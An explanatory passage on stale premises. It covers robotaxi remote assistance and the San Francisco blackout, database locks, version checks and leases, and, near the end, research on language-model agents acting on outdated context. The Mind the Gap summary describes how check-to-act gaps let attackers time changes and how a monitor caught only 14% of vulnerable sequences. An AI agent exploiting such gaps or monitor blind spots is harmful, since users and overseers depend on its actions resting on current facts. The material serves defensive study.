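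According to Waymo, its human agents can see camera feeds, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and agents need separate certification for each type. Because agents move from car to car, they start each request without having followed the trip, and may not find out, for example, that an officer waved the car back two minutes earlier.

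The car still drives itself, so it can wait before acting on a human's advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a human agent proposes a path, but the car waits before taking it because it has detected a cyclist about to ride across. With remote driving, a person operates the car directly, so a delay in the video feed can cause a crash.

Some companies allow a little of both. Tesla says in its reply that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, in which an agent prompts the car to creep forward at 2 mph. By February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

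Some questions require the car to stay stopped until someone answers, and others don't. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a human agent replies, so a slow answer to one of those does little harm. When the car won't move without an answer, it blocks the road for as long as its question is in the queue.

### What triggers a request

A trigger is the condition that makes an agent ask a human for help. The triggers for driverless cars fall into roughly five groups:

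| Trigger | Example | If the car is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own uncertainty | It can't tell which lane the cones close | No request, because the software isn't uncertain |
| Lack of progress | It has stood still for two minutes | No request while it is moving freely |
| A recognised type of scene | A collision or a dark traffic light | No request if the software misclassifies the scene |
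| A call from a passenger or the police | An officer scans the code on the car | Works, but often too late |
| A pattern across the fleet | A sudden rise in questions about dark lights | No alert unless other cars send questions |

Waymo's cars sometimes send a request to a human even when they could confidently proceed, which suggests that certain types of scene can trigger a request, as well as uncertainty. After a collision, an alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second.

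The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional wrote in its reply that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, such as a vehicle the car couldn't get around. Better lane changing has cut that to about 6%. The remaining questions are probably harder for people too, since the cars now handle many of the easy ones themselves.

The Phoenix cars that drove past ramp closure signs show how the first three triggers can fail together. The software didn't recognise the closure, so the closure couldn't raise its uncertainty. The cars were making good progress and, as far as the software could detect, were on an ordinary ramp. A passenger or a police officer could have called, but only after noticing that the car was going the wrong way.

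Making the cars less confident before they proceed doesn't solve this. Suppose the software gives a closed ramp only a 1% chance of being closed. To catch the closure, the car would have to ask about every ramp with at least that chance, most of which would be open. If 3,000 cars each asked one question a minute, 70 human agents taking 30 seconds per answer would get more than 20 times as many questions as they could handle.

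Staff could instead check a random sample of the places that cars pass with confidence. At one junction or ramp per car per minute, a 1% sample comes to 30 checks a minute, which is manageable. This would work well for finding common mistakes but poorly for rare ones. The chance of picking even one of the six Phoenix entries would have been about 6%. For planned closures, a better trigger is when the car's assessment conflicts with an outside source, such as a road agency's list.

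### Staffing and the Markey investigation

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty, or one for every 43 cars. Axios reported that in March 2026 half were in Arizona and Michigan and half were in two cities in the Philippines. The American staff include an Event Response Team, which handles collisions, the police and towing.

Whether one human agent is enough for 43 cars depends on how often the cars need help. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies refused to disclose that frequency. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since so many resolve themselves.

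Waymo has a point that a car that sends many cautious questions may be safer than one that sends none, as the cars in Phoenix show. But the request rate also determines how much spare capacity the human agents who answer have. The useful figures for judging that capacity are the share of requests that keep a car stopped and the longest waits on a bad day. Waymo could publish those without revealing much about its software.

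The companies were more open about what their staff can do and, in most cases, about the delay in the connection:

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, propose a path | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |
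| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but it concedes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote *assistance*. The time a person takes to look and answer probably matters much more. The officer in the earlier example changes the signal every 30 seconds on average, so if an answer is based on a view of the road that is five seconds old, there is a 15% chance that the signal has changed since. Another tenth of a second, the difference between Waymo's American and overseas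 centres, adds about 0.3 percentage points.

Waymo was also the only company with staff overseas. These agents need a local driving licence but not an American one, which is a reasonable worry when a question depends on American traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States.

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on 31 March to investigate, but acknowledged that remote staff may be an important safety backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill to set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, and for delays. In July NHTSA opened a public docket for new guidance on driverless cars, including on remote assistance.

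### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a human agent to confirm that the car should go. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that the cars wait at the junction until an agent responds.

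The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more questions than normal and the answers slowed down, so some cars stood at junctions with unlit signals and added to the congestion. The sun sets at about that time in December, which may have made the signals harder to recognise, but Waymo gives no reason for the timing. At about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking or recalling its cars more quickly.

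Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if every one had happened at a dark signal, the software would have handled more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop.

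Waymo vehicles stalled about 1,500 times, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* by Conklin (2026), who lobbies for California's cities. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from the California state senator's office, gives this as the number of vehicles that stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure evidently counts stalls. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves about 60 that staff or emergency crews had to deal with in person. Conklin also reports that dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for help from the company.

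This example, with invented request rates, shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, so they clear 140 a minute. On a normal evening, 3,000 cars send one request an hour each, or 50 a minute, and the agents are idle most of the time. Then the lights go out where 1,000 of the cars are, and each of those cars starts to send a request every five minutes. Those cars now send 200 requests a minute and the other 2,000 send 33. The total is about 233, so the backlog at first grows by 93 a minute.

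It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If every request holds its car still, the queue settles when

1,000 ÷ (5 + *w*) + 2,000 ÷ (60 + *w*) = 140,

where *w* is the average time in minutes from request to answer. This gives about 4.2 minutes. At any moment, about 450 of the 1,000 cars in the blackout are then standing at a junction, and cars in other cities wait just as long for answers to unrelated questions.

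A fairly small improvement would prevent this. If the cars in the blackout sent a request every ten minutes instead of every five, the total would be 133 requests a minute, just under what the agents can clear. If requests arrived at random, the average time in the queue would fall to about five seconds.

The staffing was adequate for 3,000 cars with unrelated problems, but it fails in the example because one event makes the same premise expire for 1,000 cars at once. Philip Koopman similarly called the real episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software in Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

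Hiring more people to answer the cars' questions would help, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions instead. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark lights, so that staff can act sooner.

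Marking the region works because the software's detections of dark lights are more reliable where outages are common. Suppose that on a normal day one light in 10,000 is out, and the software mistakes one working light in 1,000 for a dark one. When the software detects a dark light, the chance that it really is out is only about 9%, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a region where half the lights are out, the chance is 99.9%, so asking adds almost nothing.

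The car should also consider how long the queue for an answer is. Suppose that crossing without confirmation adds 2 units of expected harm, and that waiting at the junction adds 0.02 units per second, the figure used earlier for blocking a lane. If an answer takes 30 seconds, waiting adds 0.6 units, so the car should ask. If it takes 4.2 minutes, waiting adds about 5 units, so the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go when its turn comes. Because the queue changes during the day, a trigger for asking that is sensible at noon can be wrong at 5 p.m. at the same junction.

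Some of the stuck cars were also blocking each other, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent deals with one car at a time.

### When the person is wrong or can't help

In the Austin school bus case of January 2026, the car sent the right question to a human agent, who answered it incorrectly. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause.

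All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. It is a good reason because the assurance covers only dangers that the car can detect for itself. The software can reject a path that crosses a cyclist's because it has its own evidence about the cyclist. But it asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a false answer.

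Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who lacked American licences were overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would probably have shown them too. The agent may have misread the scene.

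Requiring more evidence for going than for stopping, as suggested earlier for officers' signals, would also protect a car against such mistakes. Suppose the software gives a 60% chance that the bus is loading, and agents are right 99% of the time. After one "No", the chance falls to about 1.5%. If passing a loading bus does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of going is about 15 units, compared with 1.2 for waiting another minute, so the car should wait. A second, independent "No" would cut the expected harm of going to about 0.15 units, and the car could go. The second agent's answer adds much less evidence if the video is blurred, because both agents may then make the same mistake.

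Sometimes nobody can solve the problem from a distance. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco. According to Cortese's office, nobody could redirect the car, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. An officer also had to drive the car away in the Austin shooting, though that took less than three minutes.

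Tesla argues that letting remote staff drive the car could shorten such episodes. Aurora argues against it, and its trucks have no remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an attacker can't take control that way. Tesla limits the risk by capping the speed and checking the connection first. That seems a reasonable compromise for a car blocking an ambulance. But a fire or a power cut can also damage the mobile network, which would make a remote driver useless, so a company still needs people nearby who can reach the car.

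### Notices from outside

An invalidation notice is a message from outside telling an agent that something it relies on has changed. It can help even a car that is confidently wrong, because the car doesn't have to notice anything. A firefighter who closes a street already knows that it is closed, and the remaining problem is to get that fact to the cars. Lawmakers have begun to require a way to do this:

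| Measure | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV rules | Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds; order cars out of a marked area within two minutes | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California's SB 1246 | Send technicians to incidents; report fleetwide failures; pay penalties for long obstructions | Law since 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2028 |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | National versions of the 30-second and two-minute rules | Proposed in Congress in July 2026 |

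The state adopted its rules in April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that companies must keep a telephone line for police, firefighters and other emergency officials and respond within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link to a remote person. A 30-second response would have been much better than 53 minutes, but the rule only limits how long a company can take to answer, so the car may still block the street long after somebody picks up.

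Under the second rule, local emergency officials can geofence an area by marking it on an electronic map. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and avoid the area, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that doesn't comply. The rule covers public safety incidents, so a road crew closing a freeway lane probably couldn't use it.

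CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the law Cortese wrote, which will require companies to send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one. If the whole fleet fails, companies will have to tell cities where the cars are. They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. This responds directly to the power cut, but capacity for 1,000 sessions is of little use with only 70 people to answer them. Remote *drivers* will have to be in the United States, but Waymo says it has none, so its agents in the Philippines could probably continue working.

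The penalties are the weakest part of the law. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports penalties of up to $10,000 when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. If a car blocked an ambulance for three minutes, as in Austin, its owner would pay nothing under that provision, though three minutes can matter to a patient. The law's reporting rules may do more good. Companies must send the state data on obstructions and response times every quarter, and the state must publish summaries.

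The federal bill would require the 30-second hotline within 90 days of becoming law, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). It would let officials keep cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, again with two minutes to comply, and would allow civil penalties for violations. Unlike NHTSA's July letter to developers, it would be binding. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Texas has its own rules, which require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

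Two minutes is fast for a company, but a car going 25 mph covers more than a kilometre in that time. The official also needs time to send the notice. In Austin, the first car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. The city would have had to mark the area within six minutes of that call, while its dispatchers were handling a mass shooting, for the company's two minutes to run out before the car blocked the ambulance.

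A late notice can make things worse for cars already inside the area. An order to leave sets them all moving just as the ambulances arrive, and they may have to turn round in narrow streets. The Austin car was blocking the road partway through a U-turn. A car parked safely at the kerb should often stay there, so officials should be able to tell cars to stay still as well as to leave.

A false notice to stay away usually does less harm. If an official marks the wrong street, some passengers arrive late or have to walk. A forged notice is more serious, because somebody could use forged notices to close every street but one and crowd the cars onto it. Companies therefore need to verify who sent each notice within the two minutes, before the cars act on it.

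The notice can also go out of date. If nobody cancels it after the fire is out, cars will keep avoiding an open street. The 72-hour limit in the federal bill works like the expiry dates described earlier, but three days is far too long for a small fire. A false message that a street has *reopened* is more dangerous because it may send cars into a scene where crews are still working. A car told that a street has reopened should treat the message as permission to look at the street again, and should still stop for any cones or officers.

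## How software checks that what it read still holds

A program that reads a file, works on the contents and saves a new version depends on the premise that nobody else has changed the file in the meantime. Suppose a hospital keeps its count of glove boxes in a file. Program A is recording that three boxes have left the store, and program B is recording that another four have left.

| Step | Program A | Program B | Count in the file afterwards |
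|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Writes 7 | | 7 |
| 4 | | Writes 6 | 6 |

Seven boxes have left, so the file should say 3, but B has wiped out A's change. Programmers call this a lost update.

B could read the file again just before it writes. This shortens the time between checking a fact and acting on it, but A may still write in between. Suppose other programs change the count at random, every ten minutes on average. If B works for five minutes without rereading the file, there is a 39% chance that the count has changed. If it rereads the file a millisecond before writing, the chance of a change in between is about 1 in 600,000. A company that makes a million such writes a day would still lose one or two updates daily.

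The gap between checking and acting can also be much longer than the programmer intended. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this caused a large outage of Amazon's cloud services in October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB, a database service, through an address record. Three copies of a program update that record by applying plans that list which servers to use. Each copy checked once, before it started applying its plan, that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

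One copy then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its own old one, which the second copy then deleted. This left the record with no addresses. New connections failed from 11.48 p.m. until engineers restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m.

To avoid acting on an outdated fact, a system has to check the fact and act on it in a single step that no other program can interrupt, or keep the fact from changing between the check and the action.

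### Locks

A lock keeps other programs out of a file until the program holding it has finished. If A locks the count before reading it, B has to wait until A has written 7. B then reads 7 and correctly writes 3. The premise can't expire while A is working, so A doesn't need to check it.

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, listed the costs. A program generally has to lock even the data it only reads. Two programs can each hold a lock that the other needs, which is called a deadlock and lasts until one of them gives up. Most locks also turn out to be unnecessary. If two programs each work on one of 10,000 records at random, they need a lock only about once in 10,000 transactions. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect together or not at all.)

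A program that stalls while holding a lock blocks everyone else who needs the data. Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Amazon database in *Aurora DSQL* and name stuck lock holders as a frequent cause of instability. They have seen several incident reports in which operators went to lunch while holding locks.

### Version checks

A version check is a test, made at the moment of acting, that data has not changed since the program read it. Everyone can work at the same time, and the system looks for conflicts at the end. Kung and Robinson called this approach optimistic and divided each transaction into three phases:

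1. **Read.** The program reads what it needs without locking anything, and makes its changes on private copies. The system records everything the program read (its read set) and everything it changed (its write set).
2. **Validate.** The system looks at every transaction that finished after this one began. If any of them changed something in this transaction's read set, validation fails and the program starts again with fresh data.
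3. **Write.** If validation succeeds, the system replaces the originals with the private copies.

For transaction *j* to pass, each transaction *i* that finished in the meantime must satisfy

*W*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ = ∅,

where *W*ᵢ is the write set of *i* and *R*ⱼ is the read set of *j*. In the simplest version, only one transaction at a time can validate and write, so nothing can change between the two. In the glove example, A's write set contains the count, which is also in B's read set. B therefore fails, starts again, reads 7 and writes 3.

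The drawback of this method is repeated work. There is little of it when conflicts are rare, and Kung and Robinson calculated that two simultaneous insertions into a large database index would conflict less than 0.07% of the time. But the amount of repeated work grows quickly with the length of the task. If the data a task has read changes every ten minutes on average, the earlier formula for ageing facts gives a five-second task a 99% chance of passing and a one-hour task a 0.25% chance, so the one-hour task would need about 400 attempts on average.

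If a transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson's optimistic method runs it once more while blocking all other transactions from writing. This amounts to locking the whole database, so the method still occasionally needs a lock.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for requests between browsers and servers, defines a version check for the web. When a program fetches a page, the server can attach an entity tag, a label for that exact version. When the program sends back a changed page, it includes the tag in a line called If-Match. The server compares this tag with the page's current one just before making the change. If they differ, the server refuses the request with the code 412, "Precondition Failed".

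The standard allows an exception that can cause lost updates again. If the page already matches what the request would have produced, the server may report success. Suppose A and B both read a count of 10, and each tries to write 9 to record *one* box leaving. A's write goes through. B's tag no longer matches, but the count is already 9, so the server may tell B that its write succeeded, and the file then shows one box too many. Fielding warns of this and recommends that servers always refuse in such cases.

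B also can't assume that the server checked. On the mailing list of the group that maintains the standard, Thomson (2025) explained that support for these conditions is optional and that most web pages don't have it. Strauss wrote in the same discussion that a server may ignore If-Match for any page it doesn't label with a tag. A program can therefore send a correct request, receive a success reply, and still have overwritten somebody's work. If a page arrives without a tag, the program should treat it as unprotected.

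### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving a fact a guaranteed lifetime. A computer that fetches a file from a server also gets a lease on it, say for ten seconds, during which it can use its copy without checking whether the original has changed. The server won't accept a change until the leaseholder has approved it and discarded its copy, or the lease has run out. A working lease therefore guarantees that the copy is current while it is in use, whereas expiry by age alone, as in the age of information, only makes this likely.

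If a computer reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers about 1 + *Rt* reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease covers 9.6 reads and cuts the checking traffic to roughly a tenth. Longer leases save little more and cause longer delays when a leaseholder crashes, because anyone who wants to change the file has to wait for the lease to run out.

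Leases depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the leaseholder's runs slow, the server may accept a change while the leaseholder is still relying on its copy. Errors in the opposite direction only cause extra requests.

A lease can also run out without its holder detecting it, even if both clocks are right. In Kleppmann (2016), *How to do distributed locking*, a program gets a lease to change a file and then freezes, perhaps because the system has paused it to free memory. The lease runs out, and a second program gets a new lease and changes the file. The first program then resumes where it stopped and overwrites the change.

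A program that checks its lease just before writing can still write after the lease has expired, because the program may freeze between the check and the write, or the request may be delayed on the way. In an incident at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. The problem has affected HBase, a widely used database. The etcd project, which makes software for coordinating computers, has published two small programs that reproduce it.

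The remedy is to number the leases. If the first program's lease is number 33 and the second's is 34, each program sends its number with every write. Once the storage system has processed a write numbered 34, it rejects any numbered 33. The storage system thus does its own version check, which works however long the first program was frozen. The storage system should also record the number when the second program *reads* the file. Otherwise the late write could arrive after that read, and the second program would then overwrite it. A similar rule, with the address record rejecting any plan older than its current one, would have blocked the old plan in the Amazon outage.

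That outage also caused a different problem with leases. Amazon's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, but renewal relied on the database that had failed. Customers' existing machines kept running, but as the leases ran out, the software stopped treating those servers as available for new machines. When the database came back at 2.25 a.m., so many leases needed replacing that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. According to AWS, engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and it was 5.28 a.m. before every server had a lease again. As in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars created a similar queue, one failure had caused a very large number of requests at once.

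### Notifications

A server can also keep a list of every program that has a copy of a file and send each one an invalidation notice when the original changes. The programs then don't have to keep checking copies that are still current. However, a program that receives no notice can't distinguish between an unchanged file and a lost notice. Geofence notices to driverless cars have the same weakness.

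According to Gray and Cheriton, the server of the Andrew file system, a shared storage system of the 1980s, allowed a change to a file even if it couldn't reach a computer that held a copy. That computer might then continue to use the old copy. Each computer contacted the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. Gray and Cheriton suggested giving each copy a short lease instead. The server would wait for an unreachable computer's lease to run out before it accepted the change.

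Notices are useful for stopping an agent before it wastes an hour of work. But even a notice that arrives can come just after the agent has acted, so the agent still needs a version check when it writes.

### Two doctors on call

In the glove example, both programs changed the same number. The problem is harder when they change different records. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012), a paper on a popular database, gives the example of a hospital that must always have at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both want to go home. Each uses a program that checks whether at least two doctors are on call and, if so, signs its user off.

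If the programs run one after the other, the second finds only one doctor on call and rejects the change. If they run at the same time, each working from a snapshot of the database taken when it started, both find two doctors on call. Alice's program then changes her record, Bob's changes his, and the hospital has nobody on call.

Many databases check only whether two simultaneous transactions changed the same record. That check passes here because neither program overwrote the other's work. If Alice's program finishes first, the result for Bob depends on which records the database compares with the one that Alice's program changed:

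| Records compared | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob's program changed (Bob's) | None | Bob signs off and nobody is on call |
| Those Bob's program read (Alice's and Bob's) | Alice's record | Bob's program has to start again, and then refuses |

Database researchers call this error write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) points out that it becomes a practical problem when a rule connects the records that the two transactions change. If-Match can fail in the same way if each doctor's record is a separate web page, because the tag on Bob's page still matches and the server never checks Alice's.

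An agent must therefore recheck everything its decision relied on, including what it doesn't change. Bob's sign-off relied on Alice being on call, so the system must check Alice's record as well as Bob's. It must also do this check and the write as a single step. Otherwise, two programs can reread the records at the same moment, each find the other doctor on call, and each sign its own doctor off.

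Locks also work, as long as they cover reads. Each program locks both records against changes when it reads them, so neither program can then write. The database breaks the deadlock by cancelling one program's transaction.

Checking the records an agent read may not be enough either, because the agent may have relied on something being absent. Suppose a program searches for operations scheduled tonight, finds none and sends the surgeon home. Somebody then adds an operation for tonight. Every record the program read is unchanged, so the system has to recheck the search itself. Ports and Grittner's database therefore also treats a new record as a conflict if it matches an earlier search.

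A program can rely on an expired premise even if it changes nothing. In another of Ports and Grittner's examples, a program reads that the current batch is number 7 and prepares to save a receipt in it. Before it does, somebody closes the batch, and a second program, which only reads data, reports the batch's total. The first program then saves the receipt in batch 7, which makes the reported total wrong. Kung and Robinson therefore treated giving an answer as equivalent to writing and required the same validation for both.

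### Why many databases allow the error

Checking reads as well as writes cancels more transactions. Aurora DSQL checks only writes, and Brooker and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that reads are much more common. They add that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora database choose the strictest setting for their live systems. Developers who need a rule like the hospital's can have the database treat certain reads like writes. They can also design the data so that two transactions that might break the rule always change the same record, such as a count of doctors on call that every sign-off has to update.

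Ports and Grittner argue that this leaves too much to the programmer, who has to consider every transaction together with every other that might run at the same time. 200 types of transaction make 20,100 pairs, including each type paired with itself. Wisconsin's court system, where Grittner worked, had hundreds of database tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries, so keeping such an analysis up to date wasn't feasible. The errors are also silent, so staff may not discover the bad data until much later.

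Their own method tracks what each transaction reads and cancels a transaction when it detects a pattern that every error of this kind contains. It sometimes cancels harmless transactions, but in their tests it reduced performance by less than 7% compared with checking writes alone. Their argument is the better one for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, because nobody can examine its transactions in advance.

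### What a version check can't do

A version check detects that something changed but not whether the change matters. If somebody corrects the phone number in Alice's record, Bob's program may fail validation even though Alice is still on call. Ordinary validation treats everything a program has read as a premise, whereas the triangle table described earlier lists only what the remaining steps need. Bob's program could avoid the false alarm by asking the database to check that another doctor is on call when it performs the write. But somebody would then have to list every condition that matters, and such a list is never complete.

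A version check also detects only changes recorded in the system. If Alice goes home ill without telling anyone, the record still lists her as on call and its version number stays the same. Bob's program passes every check, and the hospital has no doctor. An unchanged version number shows that nobody has edited the record, which is good evidence about the world only if somebody updates the record promptly.

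Finally, a version check can't undo an act. In Kung and Robinson's scheme, a transaction that fails the check only has to repeat some work, because its changes are still on private copies. A payment, a sent email or a drug that a pump has delivered has no private copy to discard. If an agent pays a $500 invoice and then finds that a colleague had already paid it, starting again won't bring the money back.

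An agent has to check that an invoice is still unpaid before it sends the money, but the invoice can change after the check because the database and the bank don't act in a single step. The agent can reduce this risk by first changing the invoice from "unpaid" to "payment in progress", with a version check that lets only one program succeed. It then sends the money and marks the invoice as paid. If it crashes between the two updates, it will find "payment in progress" when it restarts, with no record of whether the money left.

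If the bank accepts a unique reference with each payment and ignores repeats, the agent can safely send the payment again. Otherwise somebody has to look at the bank statement before the agent continues. A refund can repair some mistakes, but it is a new payment that the supplier has to agree to make.

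## What language-model agents do when their context is stale

A database can reject a write that relies on an old copy of the data, but nothing similar protects the text in a language model's prompt. Unlike a car's cameras, most of an agent's tools return information only when the agent calls them, so it has to decide to check a fact again before it gets any evidence that the fact has expired.

### How context goes stale

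The simplest case is a file that a colleague has rewritten since the agent read it an hour ago. Web pages can change within seconds, so a price may be different by the time a browser agent clicks "buy". The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes research that found this problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

Coding agents often search an index of a project instead of opening its files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an index built from a commit, which is a saved version of the project. If somebody then edits a function without committing the change, a search still returns the old definition. Checking the commit doesn't help, because two agents can start from the same commit and make different edits.

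A search can also return a mixture of old and new information. After an edit, a search service may update its copy of a function before it updates its list of the places that call the function. According to *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026), the answer can then describe a state of the project that never existed. An entirely old answer is less harmful, because it is consistent and the service can label it as old. The paper proposes that the service take every fact in an answer from a single version, or else wait or report that it is unavailable.

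When a summary leaves out when something happened, "The tests passed at 10.15, before the merge" may become "the tests pass". An agent's notes can also become wrong after it writes them. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that had to track which files were locked. Background events indicated that a file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. Notes from earlier steps helped an agent that did no reasoning at the current step, until a later event made a note wrong. That agent then barely responded to the event, whereas an agent that reasoned again at each step acted on it.

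Documents can stay wrong for much longer. Many projects have an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of every session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of these files had never changed. Busy projects fall behind too. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its instruction files still listed version 18 for 13 days.

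### The gap between checking and acting

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for tasks in which an agent reads something and later acts as if it were still true. They examined 66 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, each with at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 had this weakness. A change could cause trouble in those 56 tasks, but the count doesn't estimate how often one does.

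They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The third defence combined two calls into one tool, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. This cut the average gap between the calls from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

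If a fact changes at random, once every ten minutes on average, shortening the gap reduces the chance of a change within it from about 1 in 350 to 1 in 8,600. An attacker can still time a change to fall within the remaining gap.

With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three runs out of 66. The 12% figure is oddly low, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, because 14% of 55 is about eight runs, which is 12% of 66. If so, most of the vulnerable runs are missing from both figures.

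### Deciding when to look again

A person who checked a share price this morning would check it again before selling, but wouldn't look up the radius of the Earth twice. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote conversations for 76 scenarios. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each came in three versions, with different delays before the question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear answer.

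A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50% on the measure. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new check. Models also made more calls as conversations got longer, as if they were using the number of messages as a rough clock.

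A timestamp shows how old a fact is but not how fast that kind of fact changes, and the models seemed to make little use even of the age. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 family of open models contained a timestamp. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but few other models. Cheng and colleagues also trained small open models on the human judgements, which produced large gains. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

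*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone where messages arrive and the clock runs while the model is thinking. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The program adds notifications of important events to the prompt before each call to the model, so the agent doesn't have to work out for itself that something has changed.

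Even with these notices, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed only 40.4% of the tasks that required adapting to events, compared with 69.2% of those that mainly required a long series of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best score on adaptation, 42.1%. Both are 2025 models.

Thinking for longer can make a plan go out of date. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at the high setting scored zero, but 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while it was thinking. The cautious agents in Tileworld had the same problem when planning was slow.

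### Recognising a change without finding a way round it

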